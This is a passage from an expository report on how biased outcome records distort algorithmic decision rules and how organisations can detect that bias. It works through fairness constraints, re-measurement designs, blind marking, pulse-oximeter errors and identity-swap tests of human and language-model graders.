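Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that removing predictors can help, but they do not show how to choose which ones to remove. Isley and colleagues suggest asking experts which features ought to matter and giving the model only those. They tested this on 1,112 applications to a public policy master's programme from the 2025–2026 admissions cycle. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20.

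The researchers treated these scores as the true outcome and made a biased copy by adding a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracting a similar amount from each woman's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. They trained models on the biased scores and admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. Because this level rule ranks applicants by their predicted scores, the shift does not cancel out.

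To measure a model's bias, they made a male and a female version of each application, changing names, pronouns and similar details, and compared the two predictions. Write D for the average male advantage in the predictions, D₀ for the same quantity in a model trained on the original scores, and q for how much the male version raises the probability, given what the model knows, that the applicant is a man. Then

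D = D₀ + 2b × q

The formula follows from the same averaging as in the two districts. For any set of features, the average error in the scores is b times the share of men minus b times the share of women. Raising the share of men by q therefore raises the error by 2bq. If the features contain no information about gender, q is zero and the added bias has no effect on D.

People usually prepare such documents for a model by turning them into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. With embeddings, q was 0.912 and D₀ was −0.67. For b = 2.5, the formula gives a male advantage of 3.9 points on the 4–20 scale, and the measured bias matched the formula almost perfectly. At that level of bias, the model admitted almost no women.

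D₀ is negative because the embeddings did not capture some qualifications associated with gender, so the model used gender as a proxy for them. As a result, another common repair, averaging the predictions for the male and female versions, admitted too few women. It removed women's apparent advantage, which reflected real differences in the original scores.

The rubric had 396 items that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of recommendations. A language model scored each application on every item. Models trained on these items showed almost no bias at any value of b. Of all the methods tested, they also admitted the most gender-balanced group and, judged by the original scores, the best qualified.

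The rubric models predicted the biased scores less accurately than the embedding models did, but predicted the original scores more accurately. An organisation that chose its model by accuracy on the recorded outcome, as is usual, would therefore have wrongly chosen an embedding model.

The test conditions favoured the rubric, though. The researchers built the rubric with staff from the same programme whose scores served as the truth, and the bias they added depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that real bias could also distort the weight of legitimate items. If women do more public service and assessors underrate women, a model will learn to give public service too little weight. A rubric also cannot correct an average. It restores the order of the applicants, which is enough to fill a fixed number of places, but a clinic with a cost rule would still compare a recorded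 effect of 8.6 with its cost.

### Equal treatment rates

An organisation can restrict the rule's decisions instead of its inputs. The simplest restriction is to require the rule to treat the same share of each group, which researchers call demographic parity or action fairness. Checking this requires no outcome data, so biased outcome measurements cannot affect the check. But the rule still uses the recorded outcome to decide how many people to treat and which ones.

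Suppose B makes up 30% of the clinic's patients, with the same scale bias and cost of 8 as before. Without a constraint, the clinic treats A and refuses B, which loses 1.2 points per patient. With equal rates, it has to treat both groups or neither. Treating everyone has an average recorded net gain of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 1.16 points, so the clinic treats everyone. The constraint eliminates the loss here because the unbiased optimal rule also treats both groups at the same rate.

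Suppose instead that the assessor takes 14 points off the scores of B's treated patients, so that B's recorded effect is −2. The average recorded net gain from treating everyone is then 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6 points, so the clinic satisfies the constraint by treating nobody, and the loss rises from 1.2 to 2.6 points per patient. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases in which constraints meant to promote fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

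Equal rates are also the wrong target when the groups really differ in how much they benefit. Bearth and colleagues give the example of courses in the local language, which help foreign jobseekers but only delay native speakers' return to work. Even with accurate records, assigning both groups to these courses at the same rate would make no sense.

Their Swiss study shows how little can be lost by equalising rates in a favourable case. It used administrative records of 64,262 people who were unemployed in 2003. The outcome was how many months each person worked in the 31 months after a programme began. To make the rates more equal, the researchers replaced each person's age, past earnings and education with their rank among people of the same gender and nationality. They adjusted the predicted outcomes in a similar way, then learned a simple decision tree.

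| Rule | Average months employed | Association with gender and nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual decisions | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Tree that can use gender and nationality | 17.91 | 0.459 |
| Tree that cannot use them | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Tree with adjusted data | 17.88 | 0.077 |
| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

The adjustment reduced employment by about 0.03 months per person, or less than a day. Sending everyone to a computer course would have reduced it only slightly more. Choosing programmes individually with such a tree added almost nothing in this setting, so there was little gain for the constraint to reduce. About 5% of people did worse under the adjusted tree than under the tree that could not use gender and nationality, and about 5% did better, which the averages do not show.

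Bearth and colleagues treat recorded months of employment as the true outcome. If the records missed more of one group's jobs, the treatment rates in the table would still be correct, but the estimated loss of employment from equalising them might not be.

### Equal recorded outcomes

A more ambitious requirement, which Frauen and colleagues call value fairness, is that the groups fare equally well under the rule. In one version, the groups' average outcomes may differ by no more than a chosen amount, and in another the rule maximises the average outcome of the worse-off group. They assume that the recorded outcome is the person's actual outcome under the treatment they received, so any measurement bias enters the constraint directly.

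Equalising recorded averages can make a harmless bias harmful. Suppose the assessor scores every B patient 10 points too low, treated or not. This doesn't change the estimated treatment effects, so without a constraint the clinic correctly treats everyone, and the true averages are 60 for A and 62 for B. But B's recorded average is only 52. To equalise the recorded averages at 52, the clinic has to treat all of B but only 20% of A. The constraint lowers A's true average to 52 and leaves B's at 62, which widens the true gap from 2 points to 10. Each A patient whom the clinic turns away misses a net gain of 2 points.

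Bian and colleagues look for "doubly fair" rules, which equalise both treatment and outcomes between people who differ only in group. They prove that no such rule exists if one group has better outcomes than the other both with and without treatment. In the clinic's true outcomes, the groups are equal without the programme, so a doubly fair rule exists, but it is to treat nobody. When B's scores are 10 points too low, B appears worse off both with and without the programme, so no rule is doubly fair according to those scores. Measurement bias can therefore change whether double fairness looks achievable.

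When no rule meets both requirements, their method finds the rules that cannot become fairer in one respect without becoming less fair in the other, and picks the one with the highest average outcome. They used it on data from 335 North American undergraduates who had applied to an entrepreneurship course, with a limit of 179 places. The outcome was whether a student went on to work in a start-up. The estimated share who did so was 22%, only slightly below the 23% under the best unconstrained rule. The measure of unequal admission between men and women fell from 0.68 to 0.09, and the measure of unequal outcomes from 0.12 to 0.06. Both the average and the outcome gap are calculated from the same record of start-up work, which the analysis treats as correct. If that record missed more start-up work among women than among men, the gap that the method is meant to reduce would be partly a recording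 error.

Some constraints that use the recorded outcome still work despite particular errors in it. Liao and Naghizadeh, in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, studied a firm that accepts or rejects applicants using past records of who was qualified. Suppose group B has 100 qualified applicants, 60 of whom score above the firm's cut-off, and the records wrongly list 30% of the qualified as unqualified, regardless of score. The records then show 70 qualified applicants, 42 of them above the cut-off. The share accepted is still 60%, so a rule that equalises this share between groups in the records also equalises it among the applicants who are actually qualified.

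Recording qualified members of B as unqualified distorts the measured share of unqualified applicants whom the firm accepts. If B also has 100 unqualified applicants, 20 of whom are above the cut-off, the records will show 130 unqualified applicants with 38 above it. The apparent rate is 29% instead of 20%, so a firm that equalises this rate will be too strict with B. If the records instead list unqualified members of the favoured group as qualified, the acceptance rate for unqualified applicants stays accurate and the rate for qualified applicants is distorted. Neither error affects a rule that equalises overall acceptance rates, but errors in the applicants' scores do.

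Even the constraints that still hold when outcomes are mismeasured do not restore the right decisions. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when the records miss qualified members of the disadvantaged group, a firm required to equalise acceptance rates, either overall or among the qualified, sets its cut-offs too high for both groups. Their analysis covers accept-or-reject decisions based on predicted qualification, which are level rules, but not treatment effects.

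### Equal rates as insurance

These constraints are easiest to justify as a safeguard when an organisation suspects a bias but cannot measure it. In an experiment with American credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh treated the recorded repayment rates as true, then lowered those of Black borrowers. Even a fairly small reduction led the unconstrained lender to reject every Black applicant, and every constraint they tested prevented this. In two other datasets, constrained models trained on biased records sometimes predicted the true outcomes more accurately than unconstrained ones, because the constraint kept them from fitting the bias too closely.

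The clinic can work out whether requiring equal rates is worthwhile as insurance against bias. Suppose it records an effect of 7.2 for B, which makes up 30% of patients, and does not know whether this is correct or whether the assessor has shrunk a true effect of 12. There are enough places for everyone. If the record is correct, equal rates lead the clinic to treat B at a loss of 0.8 points per member, or 0.24 points averaged over all patients. If the assessor is biased, equal rates prevent a loss of 1.2 points averaged over all patients. The constraint is therefore worthwhile if the chance of bias is more than 0.24/(0.24 + 1.2), or one in six.

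Equalising rates as a hedge against assessor bias carries a larger potential loss when places are scarce. Suppose places cost nothing but there are only 30 for every 100 patients. Allocating them by recorded effect gives them all to A, whereas equalising rates gives 9 of them to B. Giving each of those 9 places to B instead of A loses 2.8 points if the record is correct and gains 2 if the assessor is biased, so equal rates are the better choice only if the chance of bias exceeds 58%.

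## Detecting the bias by measuring the outcome a second time

The value of equal rates as a safeguard against biased records depends on how likely that bias is. An organisation can check for bias by measuring the outcome again, for some of the same people, with a method it trusts more. The 2019 study of the care-management algorithm did this by comparing costs with measured illness, and the JTPA researchers did it by comparing a survey with employers' reports. The more trusted value is called the reference measurement, R.

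### What to test

For each patient with both measurements, the error is Y − R. The clinic sorts these patients into four cells (treated and untreated members of A and of B) and averages the errors in each. Write ē_B1 for the average error among B's treated patients, ē_B0 for its untreated patients, and so on. The quantity to test is

D = (ē_B1 − ē_B0) − (ē_A1 − ē_A0)

The first bracket is the difference in error between B's treated and untreated patients. If R is accurate, this difference estimates m₁ − m₀, the error in B's recorded effect. The second bracket does the same for A, so D is the error in the gap between the two groups' effects. A budget rule uses that gap to decide who has priority. Sign and cost rules compare each group's effect with a fixed threshold, so they require testing each bracket separately. A level rule uses only untreated outcomes, so the right comparison is ē_B0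 − ē_A0.

Comparing the average error in B with the average error in A is the wrong check for effect-based rules, as the running example shows. The table assumes that half of B's patients are treated and that A's scores are accurate.

| Bias in B's scores | Error, untreated | Error, treated | Average error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points off every score | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
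| Every score multiplied by 0.6 | −20 | −24.8 | −22.4 | −4.8 |
| 14 points off treated patients' scores | 0 | −14 | −7 | −14 |

The bias with the smallest average error makes a helpful programme look harmful. But an average error of 10 points can leave every effect-based decision unchanged. The average error can even be zero when the effect is badly wrong, for example if the assessor added 7 points to untreated patients' scores and took 7 off treated patients' scores.

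The comparison works best if the clinic assigned treatment by lottery. Otherwise, the clinic should compare treated and untreated patients with similar characteristics, because the patients it chose to treat might have had unusual recording errors even without treatment.

### How many people to measure again

Let σ be the standard deviation of the individual errors and n the number of patients in each cell. Each cell's average has a variance of σ²/n, and D combines four of them, so its standard error is 2σ/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

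n = 4 × 2.80² × σ²/δ² ≈ 31.4 σ²/δ²

If the errors have a spread of 10 points, the clinic needs about 126 patients per cell, or 504 altogether, to find a 5-point difference. Differences in how well patients recovered don't add to this spread, because the clinic compares two measurements of the same person.

In the running example, a test that can detect only differences of 5 points or more is too coarse, because B loses its priority once the assessor takes more than 2 points off its treated patients' scores. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 785 patients per cell. Testing a single bracket needs fewer patients because only two averages contribute noise. Detecting a 5-point change within one group takes 63 patients in each arm.

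If the clinic has fewer than 32 treated patients from B, it cannot reach an 80% chance of finding a 5-point difference, however many people it measures in the other cells. Even an estimate of zero would not rule out a bias large enough to reverse the clinic's priorities, because with 126 patients per cell, the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate.

The clinic should choose patients at random within each cell. If the outcome is yes or no, the sample has to include both recorded successes and recorded failures. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows why, using 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. The model wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so a check of only the postings labelled remote would have found few mistakes. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about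 8% more than the ones it identified. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and non-remote jobs was nearly 40% too low.

These labels recorded a treatment rather than an outcome, but a clinic would make the same mistake if it re-examined only the patients listed as recovered. It would find patients wrongly listed as recovered but miss those who had recovered and were listed as not recovered. Farahat also recommends hiding the outcome from whoever checks the labels. The relationship between a job's pay and a reader's verdict on whether the job was remote was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salaries as when they were hidden, although the evidence for this difference was only suggestive. The equivalent precaution in the clinic is to hide the treatment from whoever takes the reference measurement.

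### Blind re-rating in medical trials

In some medical trials, two assessors score the same patients, but only one assessor knows who received the treatment. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found 16 such trials with usable data, covering 2,854 patients with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, angina and facial wrinkles. They calculated each trial's treatment effect from both sets of scores and subtracted one effect from the other. The result is the change in error between the arms, pooled across all groups of patients.

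Assessors who knew the treatment reported a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40) than assessors who did not. They exaggerated the effect by 68%, although the interval runs from 14% to 230%. Pitre and colleagues report an exaggeration of 0.2 standard deviations, which appears to be the same result, rounded. Six of the 16 trials showed no exaggeration, while in the most extreme one the two estimates differed by 1.10 standard deviations.

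The review's criteria are also useful to anyone planning a re-rating. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which the assessors could see each other's results, or in which only a non-random subset of patients had both ratings. They also checked whether much time had passed between the ratings, whether the two assessors had different professions or used different procedures, and whether the blinded assessor could have guessed the treatment. Any of these could create a difference unrelated to bias.

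The pooled results do not show whether the exaggeration differs between groups of patients, and a single trial would usually be too small to tell. In the seven trials that reported it, the median correlation between blinded and unblinded scores was 0.67. If both sets of scores have the same standard deviation, the difference between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation √(2 × (1 − 0.67)), or 0.81, times as large. Detecting a 0.23 standard deviation difference in exaggeration between two groups would then take about 392 patients in each of four cells, or nearly 1,600 in total. The largest of the 16 trials had 980 patients.

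For yes/no outcomes, two assessors can agree about nearly every patient and still produce very different estimates of a treatment's effect. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012) reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36% on average, yet misclassified a median of only 3% of patients per trial. Suppose treatment raises B's true success rate from 40% to 60%, and the assessor wrongly records 6 of every 100 treated patients as failures but makes no mistakes about untreated ones. With equal numbers in each arm, the assessor is right about 97% of patients. But B's recorded gain falls from 20 percentage points to 14, below A's gain of 16, so a budget rule gives the places to A. An agreement rate is therefore a poor test for bias unless the clinic calculates it separately for each cell and checks the direction of the disagreements.

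Comparisons of blinded trials with unblinded ones have found much less bias. Moustgaard (2020) compared them across 142 meta-analyses and found no evidence of an average difference. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four earlier comparisons and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), where 1 means no exaggeration, although these comparisons mixed subjective and objective outcomes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out that blinded trials may also be larger and better run, which could hide or mimic an effect of blinding. Comparing two assessors of the same patients avoids this problem. But researchers may be more likely to use two assessors when they expect bias, so 0.23 could be too high for a typical trial.

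Outcomes can sometimes be re-rated without another examination. *Bias was reduced through the removal of subjective elements* (Kahan et al., 2016) examines an unblinded trial of restrictive versus liberal blood transfusion. Staff had identified some outcome events from symptoms alone. More objective methods confirmed 56% of these in the liberal arm but only 18% in the restrictive arm. Counting every event gave an odds ratio of 0.83 (interval 0.50 to 1.37), which is compatible with no effect. Counting only objectively confirmed events gave 0.50 (0.32 to 0.78), a clear benefit for the restrictive policy. An unconfirmed event may still be real, so a clinic that uses this method should make sure that staff look for confirmation equally often in both arms.

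Blind re-rating works well for finding treatment-dependent bias in human judgement. For an effect-based rule, hiding the treatment from the second assessor is usually enough. If that assessor scores B 5 points too low without knowing who was treated, the error is the same in both arms and cancels out of D. But if the assessor shrinks B's scores, part of the scale bias will go undetected. For a level rule, the second assessor must not know the patient's group either, which is hard to arrange in a physical examination. Blind re-rating also misses errors that affect both assessors' scores, as when a patient hides pain from everyone.

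The second measurement requires one more rating per patient. Several of the trials limited the extra work by having the blinded assessors rate photographs or videos, which also allows more than one rater. Even so, Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a finding that 74% of trials of muscle strength training used unblinded assessors, which should concern a rehabilitation clinic.

### Blind marking in schools

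Hiding a person's group is much easier with exam papers. In Finland, the pupil's own teacher, who can see the name, marks every high-school exit exam first. An outside marker, who cannot see the name, then gives the official mark. Sahlström and Silliman (2024) compared the two marks for 554,361 tests in *The extent and consequences of teacher biases against immigrants*. Compared with the outside markers, teachers marked immigrants 0.06 standard deviations lower relative to other pupils.

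There is no treatment in this comparison, so it measures only the difference in average error between groups. But the gap varied with how well pupils did, so estimates of treatment effects could be biased too. The gap was 0.34 standard deviations among pupils with the highest final grade, 0.14 at the next grade down, and practically zero at the three lowest passing grades. If a tutoring programme lifted an immigrant pupil from one of those lower grades to the top, and the same pattern held, the teacher's marks would understate the gain by about a third of a standard deviation, even if the teacher knew nothing about the tutoring. This works like a scale bias, and it would be hard to detect from an average gap of 0.06.

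When Sahlström and Silliman compared only pupils with the same teacher, the gap fell to 0.02. Much of the overall gap therefore arises because immigrants more often take foreign languages other than English, where teachers have more discretion and the gap is largest. An organisation that ranked pupils by teachers' marks would still underrate immigrants, but it should probably check the language exams first.

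An average error reveals little about how the error differs between groups, as two Swedish studies of marking show. *Are boys discriminated in Swedish high schools?* (Tyrefors Hinnerich, Höglin and Johannesson, 2010) found that blind marking lowered the average grade by 13%, but found no evidence that teachers had marked boys more harshly than girls. *Discrimination against students with foreign backgrounds* (Tyrefors, Höglin and Johannesson, 2015) found that teachers' generosity favoured pupils with a Swedish background by about 20% of a standard deviation.

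Many studies compare a teacher's assessment of classwork with an anonymous exam, which is cheaper than marking the same paper twice but harder to interpret. *The Extent of Bias in Grading* (Andersland, 2017) uses Norwegian data to make both comparisons. Comparing classwork with a national exam showed a statistically significant difference between boys and girls. When another teacher marked the same test anonymously, the difference was similar but not statistically significant. Some of the gap between classwork and exams could reflect a real difference in performance, because girls may do better in one setting than in the other.

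Andersland also found that blind and non-blind marks related to ability differently, even on the same test. If teachers use a narrower range of marks for all pupils than outside markers do, high scorers will get lower marks from their teachers than from outsiders. A group with many high scorers would then appear to suffer discrimination. Comparing pupils of similar ability helps to separate this effect from bias against the group.

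Double marking can detect level shifts, and also scale bias if the sample covers a wide range of ability. It cannot detect treatment-dependent bias unless some pupils received a treatment that the teacher knew about. In Finland, double marking takes researchers very little work because the exam system already requires both marks.

### A second instrument

A second person using a faulty device may get the same error, so the device needs to be checked against a different kind of measurement. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate the oxygen saturation of blood by passing red and infrared light through a finger, and their readings can be checked against a laboratory measurement of arterial blood. According to a study cited in *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, 11.7% of Black patients with an oximeter reading of 92% to 96% had a true saturation below 88%, compared with 3.6% of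 white patients.

Race is only a rough guide to skin tone, so Martin, Doidge and colleagues measured it with a handheld instrument in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026). They tested five oximeters that the English health service had given to patients for use at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. Staff in 24 intensive care units took oximeter readings from 903 patients immediately before drawing arterial blood, which gave 11,018 pairs of measurements. Readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

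Small shifts like these can have large effects at a cut-off. The health service told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Across devices, the share of readings above 94% when true saturation was 92% or lower ranged from 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin and from 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. False alarms were less common for darker skin. A level rule based on these readings would therefore tend to put patients with darker skin too far down the list.

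The errors can also distort estimates of treatment effects. All five devices read too high when saturation was low and too low when it was high, so they understate changes in saturation. Skin pigment may make this worse. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) compared readings from light and dark patches of skin on the same pigs. The signal from dark skin responded less to changes in oxygen. Suppose a device picked up 80% of a real change through light skin and 60% through dark skin. A treatment that raised everyone's saturation by 8 points would then appear to raise it by 6.4 points in patients with light skin and 4.8 points in patients with dark skin.

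Comparing two instruments can reveal both level shifts and scale bias. To test directly for treatment-dependent bias, researchers also need some patients without the treatment, but everyone in the study by Martin and colleagues was on a ventilator and receiving extra oxygen. The burden on patients depends on the reference measurement. Arterial puncture is often painful, and Putcha and colleagues cite a study in which only 1.1% of emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had the test. Martin and colleagues avoided extra punctures by recruiting patients who already had an arterial catheter, but critically ill patients may differ from people who use the devices at home.

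Patients' own reports can serve as the second measurement when no laboratory test exists. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, and Black patients report more pain than White patients with the same grade. Either the grades miss something in the knee, or the extra pain has causes elsewhere, such as stress. To test this, Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict reported pain from the X-ray alone. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the model's predictions accounted for 43%, so much of what the grades missed was visible in the images. Reported pain is inexpensive to collect, but using it to measure treatment effects is risky because patients usually know whether they received the treatment, which can influence their reports.

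### Identity swaps and AI graders

An identity swap needs no reference measurement. Researchers give assessors the same file under different names and compare the scores. Islev and colleagues describe the classic experiment, in which employers received applications that were identical except for the name. Applicants with names such as Lakisha or Jamal got significantly fewer callbacks than those with names such as Emily or Greg. In a similar experiment with 416 teachers, described in Inverness Courier's *Unconscious bias in marking sees lower grades for poor students, study suggests*, the gap in grades between pupils from richer and poorer backgrounds was 4.4 percentage points.

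A plain swap shows how much an assessor responds to the group label, but not which of the two scores is right. It also measures a difference in score levels, which may cancel out when the treatment effect is calculated. To test D, the clinic could prepare four versions of each file, describing the patient as a treated or untreated member of A or B. D is the treated score minus the untreated score for B, minus the same difference for A, with everything else in the file held constant. If repeated scores for the same file vary by 10 points, detecting a D of 5 points takes 126 files, each scored four times. Human assessors should each see only one version of a file, or they may guess the purpose of the test.

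Such tests are easy to run on language models. Adamczyk et al. (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, asked six models for advice about pupils, changing only a label such as "low-income" or "first-generation". They used 15 labels, including a neutral one, and nine levels of detail about the pupil. The resulting 243,000 responses can show whether a label matters less when the model has more information.

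*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored the same writing sample alongside different pupil profiles. Scores were lower when the profile mentioned a low-income background or a struggling public school. The order of requests within a conversation also affected the scores, so each version of a file should be scored in a separate conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so these results may not apply to current models.

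Other tests have found biases of different sizes and directions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) summarises an experiment with more than 1,000 economics papers, in which models rated papers higher under the names of prominent men and elite universities than without names. A test of nine models on machine-learning papers found a strong preference for highly ranked institutions but only small gender effects, which varied by model. In one hiring test, recent models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *Prestige over merit* also cites evidence that instructing a model to be fair often reduces the bias only superficially. A clinic that uses an AI grader should therefore test its exact version and instructions, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

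Swaps miss any bias that doesn't depend on the label. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines one possible source of such bias, the natural differences in how students write. A grader that marked down a dialect would give the same score under every name, so a swap wouldn't detect the bias. A swap also has to change more than the name. In their admissions test, Islev and colleagues also changed details such as family terms and gendered organisations, and replaced each name with that of another applicant from the same country.

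Testing a model trained on the records, instead of the assessor who produced them, has a further limitation. As in the admissions test, the model can use gender as a proxy for missing qualifications even if the records are unbiased. Islev and colleagues suggest this may explain why an Amazon hiring algorithm penalised the word "women's" on CVs, a penalty people usually attribute to biased hiring records. Bias in a trained model is therefore a reason to check the records, but it does not prove they are wrong.

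### When the reference is biased too

All the other designs depend on the reference measurement, which may have its own bias. In *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment*, Lee and Newton (2021) reviewed 22 studies and warned that a gap between teachers' assessments and test results does not prove that the teachers are biased. The tests could be biased instead, or both could be.

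The test estimates D_Y − D_R, where D_Y is the distortion in the recorded outcome and D_R is the distortion in the reference, each measured against the true outcome. For effect-based rules, the reference doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its error changes by the same amount between untreated and treated people in both groups. For example, a physiotherapist whose scores are 5 points too low for everyone in B is still a good reference for D.

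A bias that both measurements share is more dangerous because it cancels out when they are compared. In Finland, outside markers could not see pupils' names, but they might still have marked down immigrants' grammar. They could also see the teacher's mark, which may have influenced their own. Sahlström and Silliman therefore treat their estimate as a lower bound. If the reference is biased in the same direction as the records, but less strongly, the true bias is larger than the measured one.

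Two imperfect measurements can still narrow down the true effect. Suppose the clinic's assessor records an effect of −2 points for B, and a physiotherapist who does not know who was treated finds an effect of 11. The estimates are 13 points apart, so, leaving chance error aside, at least one must be wrong by 6.5 points or more. If the clinic has good reason to think that both understate the effect, the true effect is at least 11. If it thinks that one understates the effect and the other overstates it, the true effect is between −2 and 11, and the clinic still cannot tell whether the programme is worth its cost of 8.

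The clinic may also be able to bound the physiotherapist's error. If that error changes the estimated effect by at most k points, B's true effect is between 11 − k and 11 + k, and treating B is the right decision under the cost rule as long as k is less than 3. The clinic would widen this range to allow for chance error. The same re-measured patients can later help to correct the rule. Deciding which group has priority requires a more accurate reference. A's true effect is 10, so even if the clinic knew that exactly, an error of just over 1 point in the physiotherapist's estimate for B could put the groups in the wrong order.

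## What the recorded data alone can and cannot reveal

Many organisations cannot measure outcomes again and have only their original records. Those records sometimes show that something is wrong, but organisations generally cannot tell from them whether a group was scored too low or really fares worse, however many records they have.

### Two explanations for the same scores

Suppose the clinic knows only that B's average score is 30 without the programme and 37.2 with it. If the assessor is accurate, B's patients recover poorly and gain 7.2 points from the programme. If the assessor multiplies their true scores by 0.6, those true scores average 50 without the programme and 62 with it, a gain of 12 points.

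The two cases match in more than their averages. A B patient with a score of 36 has either recovered to 36 or recovered to 60 and been scored by a harsh assessor. Every other B patient's score can be explained in the same two ways, so the spread of the scores and their relationship with age, injury and treatment are identical in both cases. But at a cost of 8, the clinic should refuse B patients if the scores are accurate and treat them if harsh assessors lowered the scores.

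Many other explanations also fit the records, because the records contain only the sum of the true effect and the measurement error. A true effect of zero fits if the assessor adds 7.2 points to the scores of B's treated patients, and a true effect of 20 fits if the assessor subtracts 12.8 points from them. Comparing B with A does not show which explanation is right, because the two groups may really recover differently.

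The limits of the scale can rule out some explanations. If scores run from 0 to 100 and one B patient scored 75, the assessor cannot be multiplying all of B's scores by 0.6, because that patient's true score would be 125. The factor must be at least 0.75, so B's recorded effect of 7.2 corresponds to a true effect of at most 7.2/0.75, or 9.6. A, with an effect of 10, would therefore have priority, but it would remain unclear whether B's treatment is worth its cost. This reasoning fails if the assessor is harsher with some B patients than with others.

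Records can also reveal errors that affect only some of a group's members. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled 20% of the handwritten nines in a training set as fours and trained a classifier on that set. For each training image, they estimated how much the classifier's error on test images would increase if that image had more weight in training. A cut-off on this estimate flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

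The method worked because most nines still had the right label, so a mislabelled nine stood out from similar images. But an assessor who marks down every B patient leaves no accurately scored B patients for comparison. The method also needs test images with labels the analyst can trust, and the clinic has no equivalent.

### Why accuracy and calibration checks pass

Organisations usually check a prediction model's accuracy and calibration against the recorded outcome. In a calibrated model, people with a predicted score of 48, for example, have an average score of 48. A related fairness check, called sufficiency, tests whether people with the same prediction have the same average outcome in every group.

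Suppose the clinic's model predicts a score of 48 for some patients in A and some in B, and both sets of patients average 48 in the records. If the assessor is accurate, the two sets have recovered equally well on average. If the assessor multiplies B's scores by 0.6, the B patients' true scores average 80. The model passes all these checks in either case, because they use only predictions and recorded scores, which are the same in both.

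Mhasawade and colleagues build their definition of label bias on this gap. Let G be a person's group and h(X, G) the best possible prediction of the recorded outcome from their characteristics and group. The recorded outcome is biased if this prediction fails sufficiency for the true outcome:

E[Y* | h(X, G), G = A] ≠ E[Y* | h(X, G), G = B]

By this definition, predicting a biased outcome more accurately cannot remove the bias. It can also make the decisions worse, as Mhasawade and colleagues found with the synthetic care-management data. They first trained a model to predict medical spending without using race. It failed the sufficiency check for spending because White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race to the model removed this difference at the referral cut-off score, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with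 the same score.

An analyst who saw only the spending data would have counted the change as an improvement. Mhasawade and colleagues could see the harm because they treated chronic conditions as an unbiased second measure of health. They leave open whether anyone can identify a biased outcome without such a measure. In their simulations, the violation appeared smaller when the unbiased measure was noisier, so a noisy second measure can make a serious bias look minor.

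### Adding assumptions: the desert decision

Assumptions about how the bias works can take the place of a second measurement. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) applies this idea to yes/no decisions such as hiring and lending. Its true outcome is the "desert decision", the decision a person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities. This is partly a moral notion, unlike an accurately measured recovery. The resulting rule is a level rule, because it predicts who deserves a yes rather than who would gain most from one.

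The method needs three conditions. People with the same relevant characteristics must deserve the same decision on average, regardless of group. The bias must run in one direction, so that nobody in the disadvantaged group gets an undeserved yes and nobody in the advantaged group gets an undeserved no. The method also needs an auxiliary variable, Z, that helps predict the deserved decision but does not influence the bias.

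Suppose Z is a test result, either low or high, and B is the disadvantaged group. Write p₀* and p₁* for the shares of people with low and high results who deserve a yes. Let b be the share of deserving B applicants who get a no, and a the share of undeserving A applicants who get a yes. For z = 0 or 1, the recorded acceptance rates are

B: (1 − b) p_z*

A: a + (1 − a) p_z*

Each group has one rate for low results and one for high results, which gives four equations. The three conditions reduce the number of unknowns from twelve to four.

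| Test result | Share of A accepted | Share of B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 12% |
| High | 55% | 30% |

Discrimination removes the same fraction of B's deserved acceptances at both test results, so it doesn't change the ratio between B's acceptance rates. Those rates are 12% and 30%, so p₁* is 2.5 times p₀*. Favouritism removes the same fraction of A's deserved refusals at both results. A's refusal rates are 72% and 45%, so 1 − p₁* is 0.625 times 1 − p₀*. The only values that meet both conditions are p₀* = 20% and p₁* = 50%. Among B applicants with low results, 20% deserve acceptance but 12% are accepted, so b is 40%. Among A applicants with low results, 80% deserve refusal but 72% are refused, so a is 10%.

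If the conditions hold, A's acceptance rate must be at least as high as B's at each test result, and a high result must change the rate in both groups, in the same direction. If the records violate any of these requirements, at least one of the conditions is false, but meeting them all does not prove the conditions true.

If the clinic adopted the condition that similar people deserve the same decision, it would be assuming that A and B patients with the same characteristics recover equally well, which is what it is trying to find out. The condition is more reasonable for deserved decisions, where many people would accept it as part of what fairness means.

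### What the method finds in the résumé data

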